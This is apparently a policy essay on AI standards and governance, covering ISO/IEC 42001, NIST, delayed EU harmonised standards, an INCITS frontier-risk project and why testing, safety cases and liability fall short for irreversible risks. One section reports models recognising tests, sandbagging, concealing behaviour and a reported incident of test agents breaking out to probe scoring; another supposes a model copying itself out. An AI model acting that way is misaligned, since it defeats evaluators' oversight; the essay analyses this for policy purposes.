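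The letter asked Ramaphosa to put seven questions to the technology companies he was meeting. How much water and electricity do their South African data centres use? Who labels their data, for what pay, and can those workers join a union? Which South African songs, voices and films did they use to train their models, and with whose permission? The letter also called for South Africans to have the same protections that residents of San José, California, were demanding. The mayor there had proposed banning secrecy agreements and public subsidies for data centres.

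People can ask these questions without understanding how a model works, and some of the questions might not have come up in a more official meeting. Organisations that choose their own agenda can question the terms of a deal instead of commenting on how a finished product behaves. But the participants were not a representative sample of South Africans, the account of their exclusion comes from them, and neither the president nor the companies had any duty to answer.

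### People who cannot attend

Anthropic's trial left out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, and OpenAI's 2025 study left out those who couldn't read English. With more time and money, organisers could include both groups, but they can't recruit people who haven't been born yet, so someone else has to represent future generations.

One way to represent future generations is to appoint an official with a duty to defend their interests. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, and public bodies there must take reasonable steps to follow the commissioner's recommendations unless they have a good reason not to. Another way is to ask living people to imagine themselves in the future. In workshops in the Japanese town of Yahaba, some residents spoke as if they were living there in 2060, and they gave more weight to long-term problems than residents who spoke for themselves.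 A citizens' assembly on AI could reserve some places for members who take on this role.

Future people can't correct a representative who gets their wishes wrong. They might want slower AI development because they would suffer from a mistake, or faster development because they would inherit any cures it produced. Representing them is even harder when the risk is extinction, because they would never exist, and philosophers disagree about whether that would harm them. The case for representation is clearer if humanity survives but permanently loses control of its future, since people would have to live with a decision they could not reverse.

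A representative of the affected public might need the power to delay some technical decisions, which would leave time to gather evidence while the decision could still go either way. In 2001, Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations who could in effect delay a bill by asking for time to prepare an opinion. Parliament did not appoint a successor when his term ended in 2006, so a similar office for AI would need legal protection from the politicians whose decisions it might delay.

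## What do today's AI standards cover, and how do they gain force?

Standards committees do much of the work of turning what the public wants from AI into instructions that companies can follow. ISO and IEC have one standard on how an organisation should run its AI activities and another on how to manage the risks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers a framework that covers similar topics, and CEN and CENELEC are writing European standards to accompany the AI Act. Companies can ignore most of these documents unless a law, a customer or the fear of a lawsuit gives them a reason to comply.

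### The two main ISO and IEC standards

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management-system standard, which means it sets requirements for how an organisation runs its processes rather than how its products perform. Managers have to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, and provide enough staff and money. The organisation has to assess the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on individuals and society, decide what to do about them, and keep records. It also has to audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct whatever went wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, such as recording where training data came from, and an organisation can leave one out if it explains why.

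ISO/IEC 23894, also from 2023, gives more detailed guidance on managing risk. It applies ISO 31000, a standard for organisations of every kind, to AI. A firm sets criteria for which risks matter, looks for risks, and estimates how likely and severe each one is. It then compares these estimates with its criteria and reduces the risks that are too high. The document contains recommendations, not requirements, so a firm can't get a certificate for following it.

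Risk-management standards define "risk" differently. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues point out in *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) that ISO 31000 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The standard for medical devices defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Under the ISO 31000 definition, a company starts from its own objectives. If these don't include protecting strangers, harm to strangers may matter only when it leads to bad publicity or a lawsuit. ISO/IEC 42001 partly addresses this by requiring an assessment of the effects on other people.

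### What does a certificate for a hiring tool prove?

Mondaq's *EU AI Act* gives the example of a sandwich shop chain that uses AI to screen job applicants' CVs. Suppose the company that makes the screening tool wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to show customers like the sandwich chain. It first chooses what the certificate will cover, such as the hiring tool alone or everything it makes. Its managers adopt an AI policy and put someone in charge.

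Staff then consider what could go wrong. For instance, a tool that learned from past hiring decisions might favour men for engineering jobs because employers hired more men. The company decides to test the tool on CVs that are identical except for the names, have a person review rejections, and log every change to the software.

The company hires a private certification body, because ISO doesn't issue certificates. The body's auditors read the records, interview staff and check whether the company follows its own procedures and meets the standard. If they find a serious gap, the company has to close it before it gets the certificate. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check every year.

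Suppose the tool shortlists 30% of men and 21% of women. Under the "four-fifths rule" used in the US, a group's selection rate may indicate discrimination if it is less than 80% of the most favoured group's rate. Women's rate is 70% of men's, so the tool would fail. ISO/IEC 42001 contains no such figure, so the auditors would ask whether the company had set its own limit, measured the tool against it and dealt with the result. A company with a looser limit and a documented reason for it might still get its certificate. A single worldwide figure would be hard to agree on because laws differ. One standards expert told Roberts and Ziosi that using a standard that followed the four-fifths rule would be illegal in the UK.

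The certificate is therefore reasonable evidence that the company looks for problems in an organised way. The records may also help a regulator or a rejected applicant's lawyer work out what happened. But the certificate doesn't prove that the tool is fair, accurate or legal, and it doesn't cover the sandwich chain, whose managers might skip the human review to save time.

The same limits apply to frontier developers. Roberts and Ziosi found that some companies, including Anthropic, had begun using ISO/IEC 42001. Outsiders can infer from a certificate that a developer has procedures for assessing its models, but they can't tell from it whether a particular model could help someone make a biological weapon.

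### The NIST framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, groups the work of managing AI risks into four functions. "Govern" covers setting policies and responsibilities, "map" covers understanding the system and who it could affect, "measure" covers testing and tracking the risks, and "manage" covers deciding what to do about them. Under each function, NIST lists outcomes an organisation should aim for and lets it choose the methods. A July 2024 supplement on generative AI adds risks such as easier access to information about chemical or biological weapons.

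NIST, a government agency, wrote the framework after public consultation, and no committee had to reach consensus on it, so it isn't a standard in the ISO sense. NIST doesn't certify anyone against it. But its simple structure makes it easy to adapt. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* calls a list of functions like NIST's the easiest approach for frontier developers to adopt, and recommends that NIST or the Frontier Model Forum build agreement on the highest-level categories.

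### Europe's late standards

The European standards have a clearer legal purpose. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI systems, such as hiring tools, that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission checks that a standard accurately reflects the law before citing it in the EU's Official Journal. Once cited, it becomes a harmonised standard in the full legal sense. A company that follows it then has a "presumption of conformity", so regulators assume the company complies with the parts of the law the standard covers unless there is evidence to the contrary.

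CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a later one of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that national members would skip the formal vote on any draft that received a positive result at the enquiry stage. Members and other interested parties would still comment at that stage, but the committee would deal with their comments in the next version, so a standard could be published with a flaw that a consumer group had already pointed out. CEN and CENELEC called the measure exceptional and temporary.

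EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to gain legal force. Digital Policy Alert records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it took effect under the AI Act on 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. The rest are still in progress. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for comment as a draft in May 2026. The planned publication dates below for cybersecurity and logging (the automatic recording of what a system does) come from iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1*.

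| European standard | Enquiry | Publication | Legal force by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | Late 2025 | July 2026 | Yes |
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | May 2026 | Still a draft | No |
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | May 2026 | Planned for 12 January 2027 | No |
| Logging (prEN 18229-1) | May 2026 | Planned for 30 May 2027 | No |

Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that a company following EN 18286 gets a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the AI Act, which concerns quality management. This legal effect is much narrower than the claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that "This standard changes everything." The European Commission wants other standards to cover Articles 9 to 15, which deal with matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. Until those standards arrive, the maker of the hiring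 tool can rely on EN 18286 to show that its quality management meets the Act's requirements, but has to find its own way to show that its data are good enough.

The delays have already changed the law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites late standards as one reason compliance has been more burdensome than expected. It postponed the rules on recruitment and several other uses to 2 December 2027, and those on AI in products such as toys and medical devices to 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed, so the rules will apply even if the standards are late again. Hiring tools already on the market when the rules take effect will generally be exempt unless their makers significantly change the design.

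EN 18286 took three months to get from adoption to the Official Journal. If the logging standard comes out on time and takes as long to get there, companies will have only about three months to use it before the recruitment rules start.

None of this covers the models that worry people most. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It was instead directing developers to the Code of Practice, which doesn't create the same legal presumption. For high-risk systems, nearly three and a half years passed between the first request for standards and the first citation. If the Commission requested standards for frontier models in early 2027 and the work took as long, the first would gain legal force in mid-2030.

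Outsiders also have trouble seeing how the committee works. According to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), a complainant had asked the Commission about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on their AI committee. The Ombudsman called for more openness in November 2026.

### How else can a voluntary document become binding?

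Some laws refer to standards without requiring any particular one. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. The framework has to describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. A developer could meet this requirement while adopting very little. But if it promises in its framework to follow a standard, it can be fined up to $1 million per violation for breaking that promise.

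A contract can make a standard binding without legislation. Walmart and other dominant buyers have changed their suppliers' behavior by demanding certificates. Roberts and Ziosi argue that this method works less well for advanced AI, because a few developers sell to customers in every sector and no single buyer has much power over them. A sandwich chain, for example, can refuse to buy from a small software company that lacks a certificate, but it has little influence over the developer of the language model inside the software.

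Another weakness of certificates is that developers keep changing their models, so a certificate for a particular model might be out of date soon after an auditor signs it. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees therefore preferred to certify the organisation. That certificate stays valid longer, but only because it guarantees less about the product.

Negligence law can give a standard some force even against a company that never agreed to follow it. In countries such as the US and England, a person suing for negligence must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Courts often consider what others in the industry do, and a published standard is convenient evidence of that. An injured person could argue that a careful developer would have run the tests a standard recommends, while a developer that followed the standard could cite its compliance as evidence of care.

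Neither argument settles the case. In 1928 two American tugs lost the barges they were towing in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, but most other tug owners didn't supply radios either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an appeal court still held the owner liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. By the same reasoning, a developer couldn't escape liability just by following the same weak standard as its competitors. California's SB 813 similarly treats compliance as relevant but not conclusive.

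Negligence law therefore gives developers some reason to take good standards seriously and not to rely on bad ones as a defense. That reason is weaker if an injured person cannot prove what caused the harm, and proving this may be hard when thousands of companies have built products on the same model.

### What 50 experts told Roberts and Ziosi

Standards bodies publish little about who drafts their documents or which companies use them, so Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts. These included people who write standards, people from rival organisations, and people in government and companies who use the standards. Insiders alone might have been too enthusiastic about standards. One interviewee said that some standards-makers treat every problem as a job for ISO.

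The experts generally thought that ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union had good reputations and sound procedures. The ISO and IEC committee on AI had 45 participating countries and 25 observers, and one interviewee said they had never worked on a more diverse standards project. But few companies had adopted the resulting standards. Industry groups and government institutes were producing similar documents, and many people felt overwhelmed by the choice.

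A country can be on the committee without anyone from it taking an active part. The experts said that civil society, small businesses and countries in the global South were underrepresented because taking part takes so much time and money. One estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable with the process. Delegations from richer countries were larger and more active, while members from the global South often abstained. Another interviewee said that large technology companies pay people to work 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five hours.

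Some companies also place employees on several national committees. Each country has one vote at ISO and IEC, so a firm with experts in ten delegations may be able to influence ten votes. But OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were largely absent from the committees. They have no tradition of working with standards bodies, and their products work without common standards. Companies could therefore heavily influence a committee that still lacks the people who know most about frontier models.

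An ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. Faster procedures exist, including one that lets an outside organisation submit its own specification for approval. Roberts and Ziosi consider even these slow compared with the pace of AI development, and they warn that their lighter scrutiny makes corporate capture more likely. Broader participation can add to the delay. Many people couldn't take part consistently, so new members joined and reopened questions the committee had almost settled. Some newcomers also didn't fully understand the procedures.

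Roberts and Ziosi suggest small, continuing grants for academics and people from the global South, along with better training. This might reduce the conflict between speed and inclusion, because with steadier attendance, fewer newcomers would repeat earlier discussions. NIST has also tried circulating early "zero drafts" for comment before a committee starts its formal work. Some civil society groups doubted that they could have much influence without participating fully.

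Roberts and Ziosi conclude that standards development organisations (SDOs) should concentrate on "trailing-edge" matters, where good practice is already known. Faster organisations, such as industry consortia and government AI safety institutes, should handle the "leading edge". For example, an ISO standard might require a developer to test a model before release, while a consortium such as MLCommons would supply and update the test. Roberts and Ziosi reject replacing the older SDOs altogether, as happened with internet standards. Companies needed common internet standards for their products to work together, whereas safety standards usually depend on outside pressure.

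Roberts and Ziosi studied fairness in language models, so applying their conclusion to extreme risks is an inference. Their findings on timing and staffing probably still apply, because the same committees would follow the same procedures. Disagreement about values might take a different form. Countries have conflicting laws on discrimination, whereas all of them would object to a model that helped terrorists make a pathogen. They might still disagree about how small the chance of that has to be. Roberts and Ziosi chose fairness partly because it was a relatively mature subject. If SDOs struggle with fairness, they will probably find newer and less familiar dangers harder.

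Leaving leading-edge work to faster bodies has a drawback for multi-stakeholder governance. Roberts and Ziosi observe that these bodies work more closely with AI companies than SDOs do. Civil society has trouble influencing ISO, but it may not be represented at all in an industry consortium.

### How do companies' safety frameworks compare with standards?

The Frontier Model Forum is the industry's main body for this faster work. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It has published a series of technical reports on frontier safety frameworks. The Forum counted 12 major developers with such frameworks when it launched the series. Its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) traces the idea to late 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI published their first versions and the research organisation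 METR wrote a guide.

The Frontier Model Forum presents these frameworks as an extra layer of scrutiny for dangers that conventional risk management might not handle well, including some that have not yet appeared. Ziosi and colleagues tested how well the two approaches fit together by comparing the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and several safety standards.

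Standards give a firm a method for finding risks, including unlisted ones. Most of the frameworks instead start from a fixed list, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI's framework covers a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and would cause immediate or irreparable harm. These conditions keep the list short, but they could exclude a danger that nobody yet knows how to measure. Meta used similar conditions but did not require the risk to be measurable.

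The frameworks also set limits differently. In the risk-management standards, risk depends on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Aviation engineers, for example, must keep the most catastrophic failures below one per billion flight hours. A frontier safety framework usually describes a capability in words, such as the ability to help a beginner make a dangerous weapon, and requires safeguards once a model has it. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers rarely explained how their test results related to the likelihood of real harm. It was also unclear whether a "high" level for cyberattacks represented as much risk as a "high" level for biological weapons.

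The frameworks are more useful when a company has to act quickly. Meta linked its thresholds to decisions to stop development, withhold the model or release it. Microsoft looked for early signs of a dangerous capability and ran deeper tests if it found them. Some frameworks also provided for incident reporting and outside testing. ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 don't explicitly cover incident reporting, and risk-management standards rarely include this kind of outside testing.

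The standards are stronger than the frameworks on management. They stress that a firm must give its risk managers enough resources, which most of the frameworks left vague or didn't mention. A company with an excellent threshold for dangerous capabilities could still have too few people to check whether a model has crossed it.

Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the thoroughness of standards with the specific triggers and tests in the frameworks. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) had already proposed a similar combination, drawing on aviation and nuclear power. It urged developers to do much of their risk assessment before the final training run, when changing course is easier.

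### INCITS project 594202x

In June 2026 a US standards committee, the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), opened what appears to be the first formal standards project to combine the two approaches. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits INCITS and other organisations that write US standards, announced the project as "Information Technology—Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI" in *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

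The framework is meant to cover the most advanced general-purpose systems and every stage of risk management. It focuses on public safety and security, including advanced cyber and biological threats. The description doesn't mention job losses or discrimination by hiring tools. The narrow scope may help the committee agree, but people who worry more about those problems will need other ways to address them.

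Rohit Israni, head of the company CertientAI, chairs the INCITS committee on AI. Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, publicly supported the project and was due to moderate a session on it with experts from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley, at an ANSI conference in July. ANSI doesn't describe a formal role for the Forum, but the Forum's members have an interest in the result, and their frameworks are an obvious starting point for the text.

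ANSI invited people from industry, government, academia and civil society to take part. Under its general rules, accredited bodies must also seek a balance of interests. For safety standards, the usual test is that no category of members makes up more than a third of the voting group. If INCITS applies that test here, developers couldn't pass a standard by themselves, and the project would come closer to multi-stakeholder governance than the Forum does. But most civil society groups would still have to do months of unpaid work to hold a seat.

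The project also seems to go against Roberts and Ziosi's advice, since it asks a traditional standards body to deal with frontier AI. It could still follow part of it by setting general duties, such as testing before release and justifying each threshold, and leaving the tests themselves to bodies that can update them every few months.

When ANSI made its announcement, the committee still had to develop the framework and was looking for contributors. ANSI gave no completion date, but if the work takes as long as an ISO standard, the framework will appear between December 2027 and June 2029. It will be voluntary, although frontier developers in California would have some reason to address it in the frameworks they publish under SB 53.

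## Where do standards fall short when a single failure could be irreversible?

The INCITS committee has to write rules for accidents that have never happened, some of which could be irreversible. Ordinary product standards depend on accident records, tests, the threat of damages and agreement among firms. There are six reasons to doubt that these will work for existential risk. Each has a reply, but some replies are much better than others.

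### Standards usually follow accidents

Standards committees work mostly from experience, and in dangerous industries some of that experience came from disasters. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compared AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and noted that several high-risk industries adopted risk limits surprisingly late, often after an accident that harmed members of the public. The US, for example, introduced safety procedures for federal dams in 1978, after several major dams had failed, including the Teton Dam in 1976.

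After the Teton Dam failed, engineers could examine what was left of it, and the country could afford to build safer dams. An existential disaster would leave either nobody alive to write a better standard or survivors with no power to enforce one.

People can also learn from near misses and smaller accidents. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, describe how the oil industry does this. Companies keep formal records of known risks, and for each one managers either have a plan to reduce it or explicitly accept it. After an accident or near miss, investigators look for risks missing from the records and add them. An AI standard could require the same. If a model tried to copy itself out of a company's computers and staff stopped it, the company would report the attempt so that competitors could check their own systems for the same weakness.

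AI companies don't yet have good incident records to learn from. Ziosi and colleagues note that many AI incident databases depend on voluntary reports, so they may contain the events that got the most attention rather than the most likely or most severe ones. Compulsory reporting would help with that, but not with near misses that nobody notices, which would be more common with a system that is good at hiding what it does. A more capable model might also do harm in a way that no earlier model could, so years of minor incidents might give little warning of it.

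Mengesha doubts that AI institutions can learn by doing, as nuclear and public health authorities did over decades, because the possible harm is growing and the time to respond is shrinking. Drills are a partial substitute, since they only cover scenarios that someone has thought of. For example, officials could rehearse what to do about a model that has escaped its developer's control but failed to improve itself, which would leave everyone unsure how dangerous it was. They might discover that the developer and the cloud company each expected the other to shut it down.

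### How many tests would be enough?

Testing lets engineers find problems without waiting for an accident, but it is a poor way to show that a failure is extremely rare. Suppose a model passes n independent tests that are representative of real use, and let p be the chance of a dangerous failure in any one use. The chance of passing every test is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester looks for the highest p that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time:

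(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a model passes 10,000 tests without a dangerous failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure. The true rate may be much lower, but the tests can't show that. If people use the model 10 million times a day, those 10,000 tests can't rule out 3,000 dangerous failures a day.

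Aviation engineers met this problem decades ago because they set a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A system that just meets this limit still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, according to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). An airliner has many critical systems, so each needs a limit roughly this strict.

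Littlewood and Strigini calculated that an assessor who starts with no opinion about the software and sees it run for t hours without failing should give it a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failing. To reach a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours, the assessor would have to watch it run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

Testing many copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that testers with 10,000 copies would wait 114 years, on average, for the first failure. Testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of such systems.

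Finding and fixing faults also gets slower as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system whose average time between failures grew less than fourfold while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so a developer that retrains a model after a failure can't simply add the new model's failure-free tests to the old one's.

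AI developers have an advantage over aircraft makers in testing, since they can run thousands of copies of a model and many tests take seconds. Three million tests may be feasible. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that faster computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible, but added that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment and the method of judging the answers are trustworthy. If an AI model judges the answers and doesn't recognise a certain kind of danger, three million clean results provide no evidence about that danger. Nobody can run a representative test of an AI takeover, so testers have to look for abilities that might lead to one.

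A good record of past projects is also weaker evidence than it seems. If an organisation's process has succeeded on all n past projects, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success on the next one at (n + 1)/(n + 2), again for an assessor with no prior opinion. A developer whose last eight models all met a strict safety target would have a 90% chance of meeting it with the ninth. This assumes that the projects are alike, which is generous for frontier AI because developers want each model to do things the last one couldn't. The weakness of this evidence seriously limits management-system standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which certify the process.

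### Can a safety case fill the gap?

Engineers know how steel behaves under load, so they don't have to rely only on tests to design a bridge that is stronger than it will ever need to be. A safety case combines this kind of knowledge with test results in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of British nuclear plants must submit one to the regulator. They list the hazards and show that the risks are "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that reducing them further would cost far more than the improvement is worth.

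An AI developer could make a safety case by arguing that a model lacks a dangerous ability or that safeguards would stop anyone from using that ability. Ziosi and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to use safety cases for particular risks. Some researchers want developers to go further and argue that the overall chance of a catastrophe stays below an agreed limit for as long as the model is in use.

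The most convincing argument for a model's safety would come from its design. Safety standards generally rank safe design above guards, and guards above printed warnings. For AI, the closest equivalent to safe design is removing dangerous material from the training data. Ziosi and colleagues cite early evidence that this can keep a model from learning complex subjects in science and engineering, though it works less well on simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Removing an ability after training is less reliable, because users can often restore it with clever prompts or further training.

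Developers can also combine safeguards. If two safeguards each miss one attack in 1,000 and their failures are independent, only one attack in a million gets past both. But Littlewood and Strigini found that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. If a tenth of the attacks that get past the first safeguard also get past the second, one attack in 10,000 gets past both, a hundred times as many. Two AI models that check each other's work may have this problem, especially if they were trained on similar data.

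*Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a better combination for some systems, in which engineers pair a complex system with a backup so simple that it may contain no faults. An assessor multiplies the chance that the complex system fails by the chance that the simple one has a fault. If each is one in 1,000, the result is one in a million, reached without running millions of tests of the whole system. A switch that cuts an AI agent's network connection might be simple enough for this, but a filter that decides whether an answer about viruses would help a terrorist could not be, because that takes complex judgement.

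*Design for Validation* proposes designing a system from the start so that engineers can rigorously check it. It quotes an official at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, who admitted that the authority could not fully verify the flight software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified. AI developers could follow this advice by choosing simpler or narrower systems, but they would give up some of the general ability that makes frontier models valuable.

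Safety cases work best where engineers understand the system well. Ziosi and colleagues warn that they are less useful when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model, and that they can't rule out unknown dangers. A mathematical proof has a similar weakness, because it applies to a description of the software and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini still thought that some safety requirements were beyond what anyone could demonstrate before a system went into use. They criticised standards that prescribe good practice without evidence of how reliable the resulting systems are. Ashmore (2014) adds in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measuring reliability is practical for some software but not all, so standards are unlikely to require it. A firm that only follows the standard may then miss a chance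 to reduce the risk. The same could happen with AI if a committee leaves out a useful measurement because some developers can't make it.

### What if a model behaves differently under test?

Calculations like the 3/n bound assume that a system behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Volkswagen broke that assumption when it sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Volkswagen's engineers did this on purpose, but an AI model might learn similar behavior during training without anyone intending it.

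Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests as tests and always behaves well in those. If it passes 10,000 tests, only 100 of them are informative, so the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 3 in 10,000 to about 3 in 100. The tester doesn't know which 100 tests these are, or even that the problem exists.

A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Collman and colleagues argue that this is most likely after a large jump in ability, when developers most need the test to work. They say researchers have sometimes found a worrying behaviour along with signs that the model was trying to conceal it. Testers may have only a short period, and perhaps none, in which they can detect an ability before models learn to hide it.

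Even a model that does not deliberately underperform in tests can do better in actual use. Ziosi and colleagues note that testers may give a model less computing power, fewer attempts or worse tools than later users will have. A test therefore shows the least a model can do. Most tests also examine one model alone, although companies increasingly run many AI agents together.

Both concerns became harder to dismiss in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents had worked together on the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test's scoring system worked. The incident shows that testers can't assume an agent will stay inside the test or leave the scoring alone, though it doesn't show that the agents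 were hiding abilities or would have behaved differently outside a test.

A better standard could address much of this by requiring developers to isolate the test environment properly, give models the best available tools, keep full records and let outsiders examine a model's inner workings as well as its answers. Ziosi and colleagues cite studies suggesting that testers who see only a model's outputs detect fewer risks. The EU's Code of Practice already requires a safety margin to allow for weak tests and for later improvements in a model, though Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often omit it.

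A standards committee can't settle by consensus how large the safety margin should be for a model that may be hiding an ability, because researchers don't yet have a reliable way to tell whether it is. The committee could easily write a margin into a standard, but no one could check whether a model met it.

### Small risks from several developers

Conformity assessment normally deals with one product or organisation at a time. Suppose there are five frontier developers, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance per year of causing an irreversible disaster. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in ten years is

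1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049, or 4.9%

If 20 developers each had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of causing an irreversible failure each year, the chance of at least one such failure over a decade would be about 18%. Even with only five developers, each would need an annual risk of about one in 50,000 to keep the combined risk over the decade to one in 1,000.

The developers' risks might not be independent. If all five shared a flawed method and always failed together, the ten-year chance of a failure would be only about 1%. A common standard could cause this dependence by spreading good methods, along with any mistakes in them, to every developer. But the developers' systems could also make one another more dangerous. A criminal might use one company's model to plan an attack and another's to write the software, without either model crossing its own developer's limit.

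Developers can also lose track of total risk by measuring only how much a new model adds compared with their previous model or a competitor's. If each new model is allowed 10% more risk than the last, the risk is about 2.6 times as high after ten models, even though every one of them passed. Ziosi and colleagues warn that risk could grow this way across the industry undetected. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's policy let the company lower its required safeguards if a rival reached the same level of ability without them.

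Engineers in other industries add up risks, and a regulator could do the same for AI. It would limit the industry's total risk and give each developer a share, much as a government might divide a pollution limit among factories. A standard could then specify how to measure each developer's share. But a standards committee can't keep a new developer out of the industry, or order a developer to stop if it ignores the standard.

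### Damages that no firm could pay

Voluntary standards get some of their force from the fear of lawsuits, but that fear is limited because a firm can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a 0.1% chance of causing $100 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the firm's expected liability is only 0.1% of $1 trillion, or $1 billion, which leaves everyone else to bear 99% of the expected harm.

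Suppose that a safeguard costs $2 billion and halves the chance of the disaster. It would reduce the expected harm to the world by $50 billion but the firm's own expected losses by only $500 million, so a firm that cared only about money would not buy it. Unlike the problem created by the liability shield in the first version of California's SB 813, this one arises even when the law holds the firm fully responsible.

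Insurance doesn't solve the problem of irreversible failures. An insurer could require safeguards as a condition of cover and charge careless developers more, but it would go bankrupt long before paying a $100 trillion claim, so it has no reason to charge for losses beyond its own assets. It also has no past claims of this kind to base the premium on.

One response is to make firms pay extra for near misses. In the example, the firm leaves $99 billion of expected harm out of its calculations. If a near miss of the same kind has a 10% chance of happening, 100 times that of the disaster, a court would have to charge the firm $990 billion for it to make up the difference. That is almost everything the firm owns, and few judges would impose it for a disaster that didn't happen. Smaller penalties would still help, as would the forfeitable bonds that Mengesha proposes, and both can be used before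 any disaster happens.

Liability may work well for harm that a company can pay for, such as harm from a faulty medical tool or a modest cyberattack. For the largest risks, a regulator has to impose duties before any harm occurs. A standard could describe those duties, but fear of having to pay damages would not be enough to make firms follow it.

### Who sets the limit, and how low?

In the industries Behrens and Özcan studied, government agencies normally decide how much risk is acceptable, and companies then have to prove that they are within that limit. They found that AI developers mostly set their own limits.

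| Activity | Limit | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear reactors | Core damage less than once in 10,000 reactor-years; a large radioactive release less than once in a million | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| UK nuclear plants | Risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million | Office for Nuclear Regulation |
| US airliners | Catastrophic failure less than once in a billion flight hours | Federal Aviation Administration |
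| AI, an example from SaferAI | At most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure | Researchers, to illustrate the format |
| AI, five developers' frameworks up to March 2025 | No stated level of remaining risk | Each developer |

The US reactor figures come from Behrens and Özcan, the British ones from Ziosi and colleagues, and the last row from Collman and colleagues. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, gave its 10% example in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* to show how to write a limit, not to recommend that figure. The damage to infrastructure in the example could mean anything from a brief power cut to thousands of deaths. Even as an illustration, though, 10% a year is very high by nuclear standards, at a thousand times the US limit for damage to a reactor core.

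The worst AI accident could also be far worse than the worst nuclear one. Suppose society tolerates a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that kills 1,000 people, which is an average of 0.001 deaths per year. To keep the same average for an accident that kills 8 billion people, the limit would be about one in 8 trillion per year, before counting future generations. No test or safety case for a complex model could support a probability that low.

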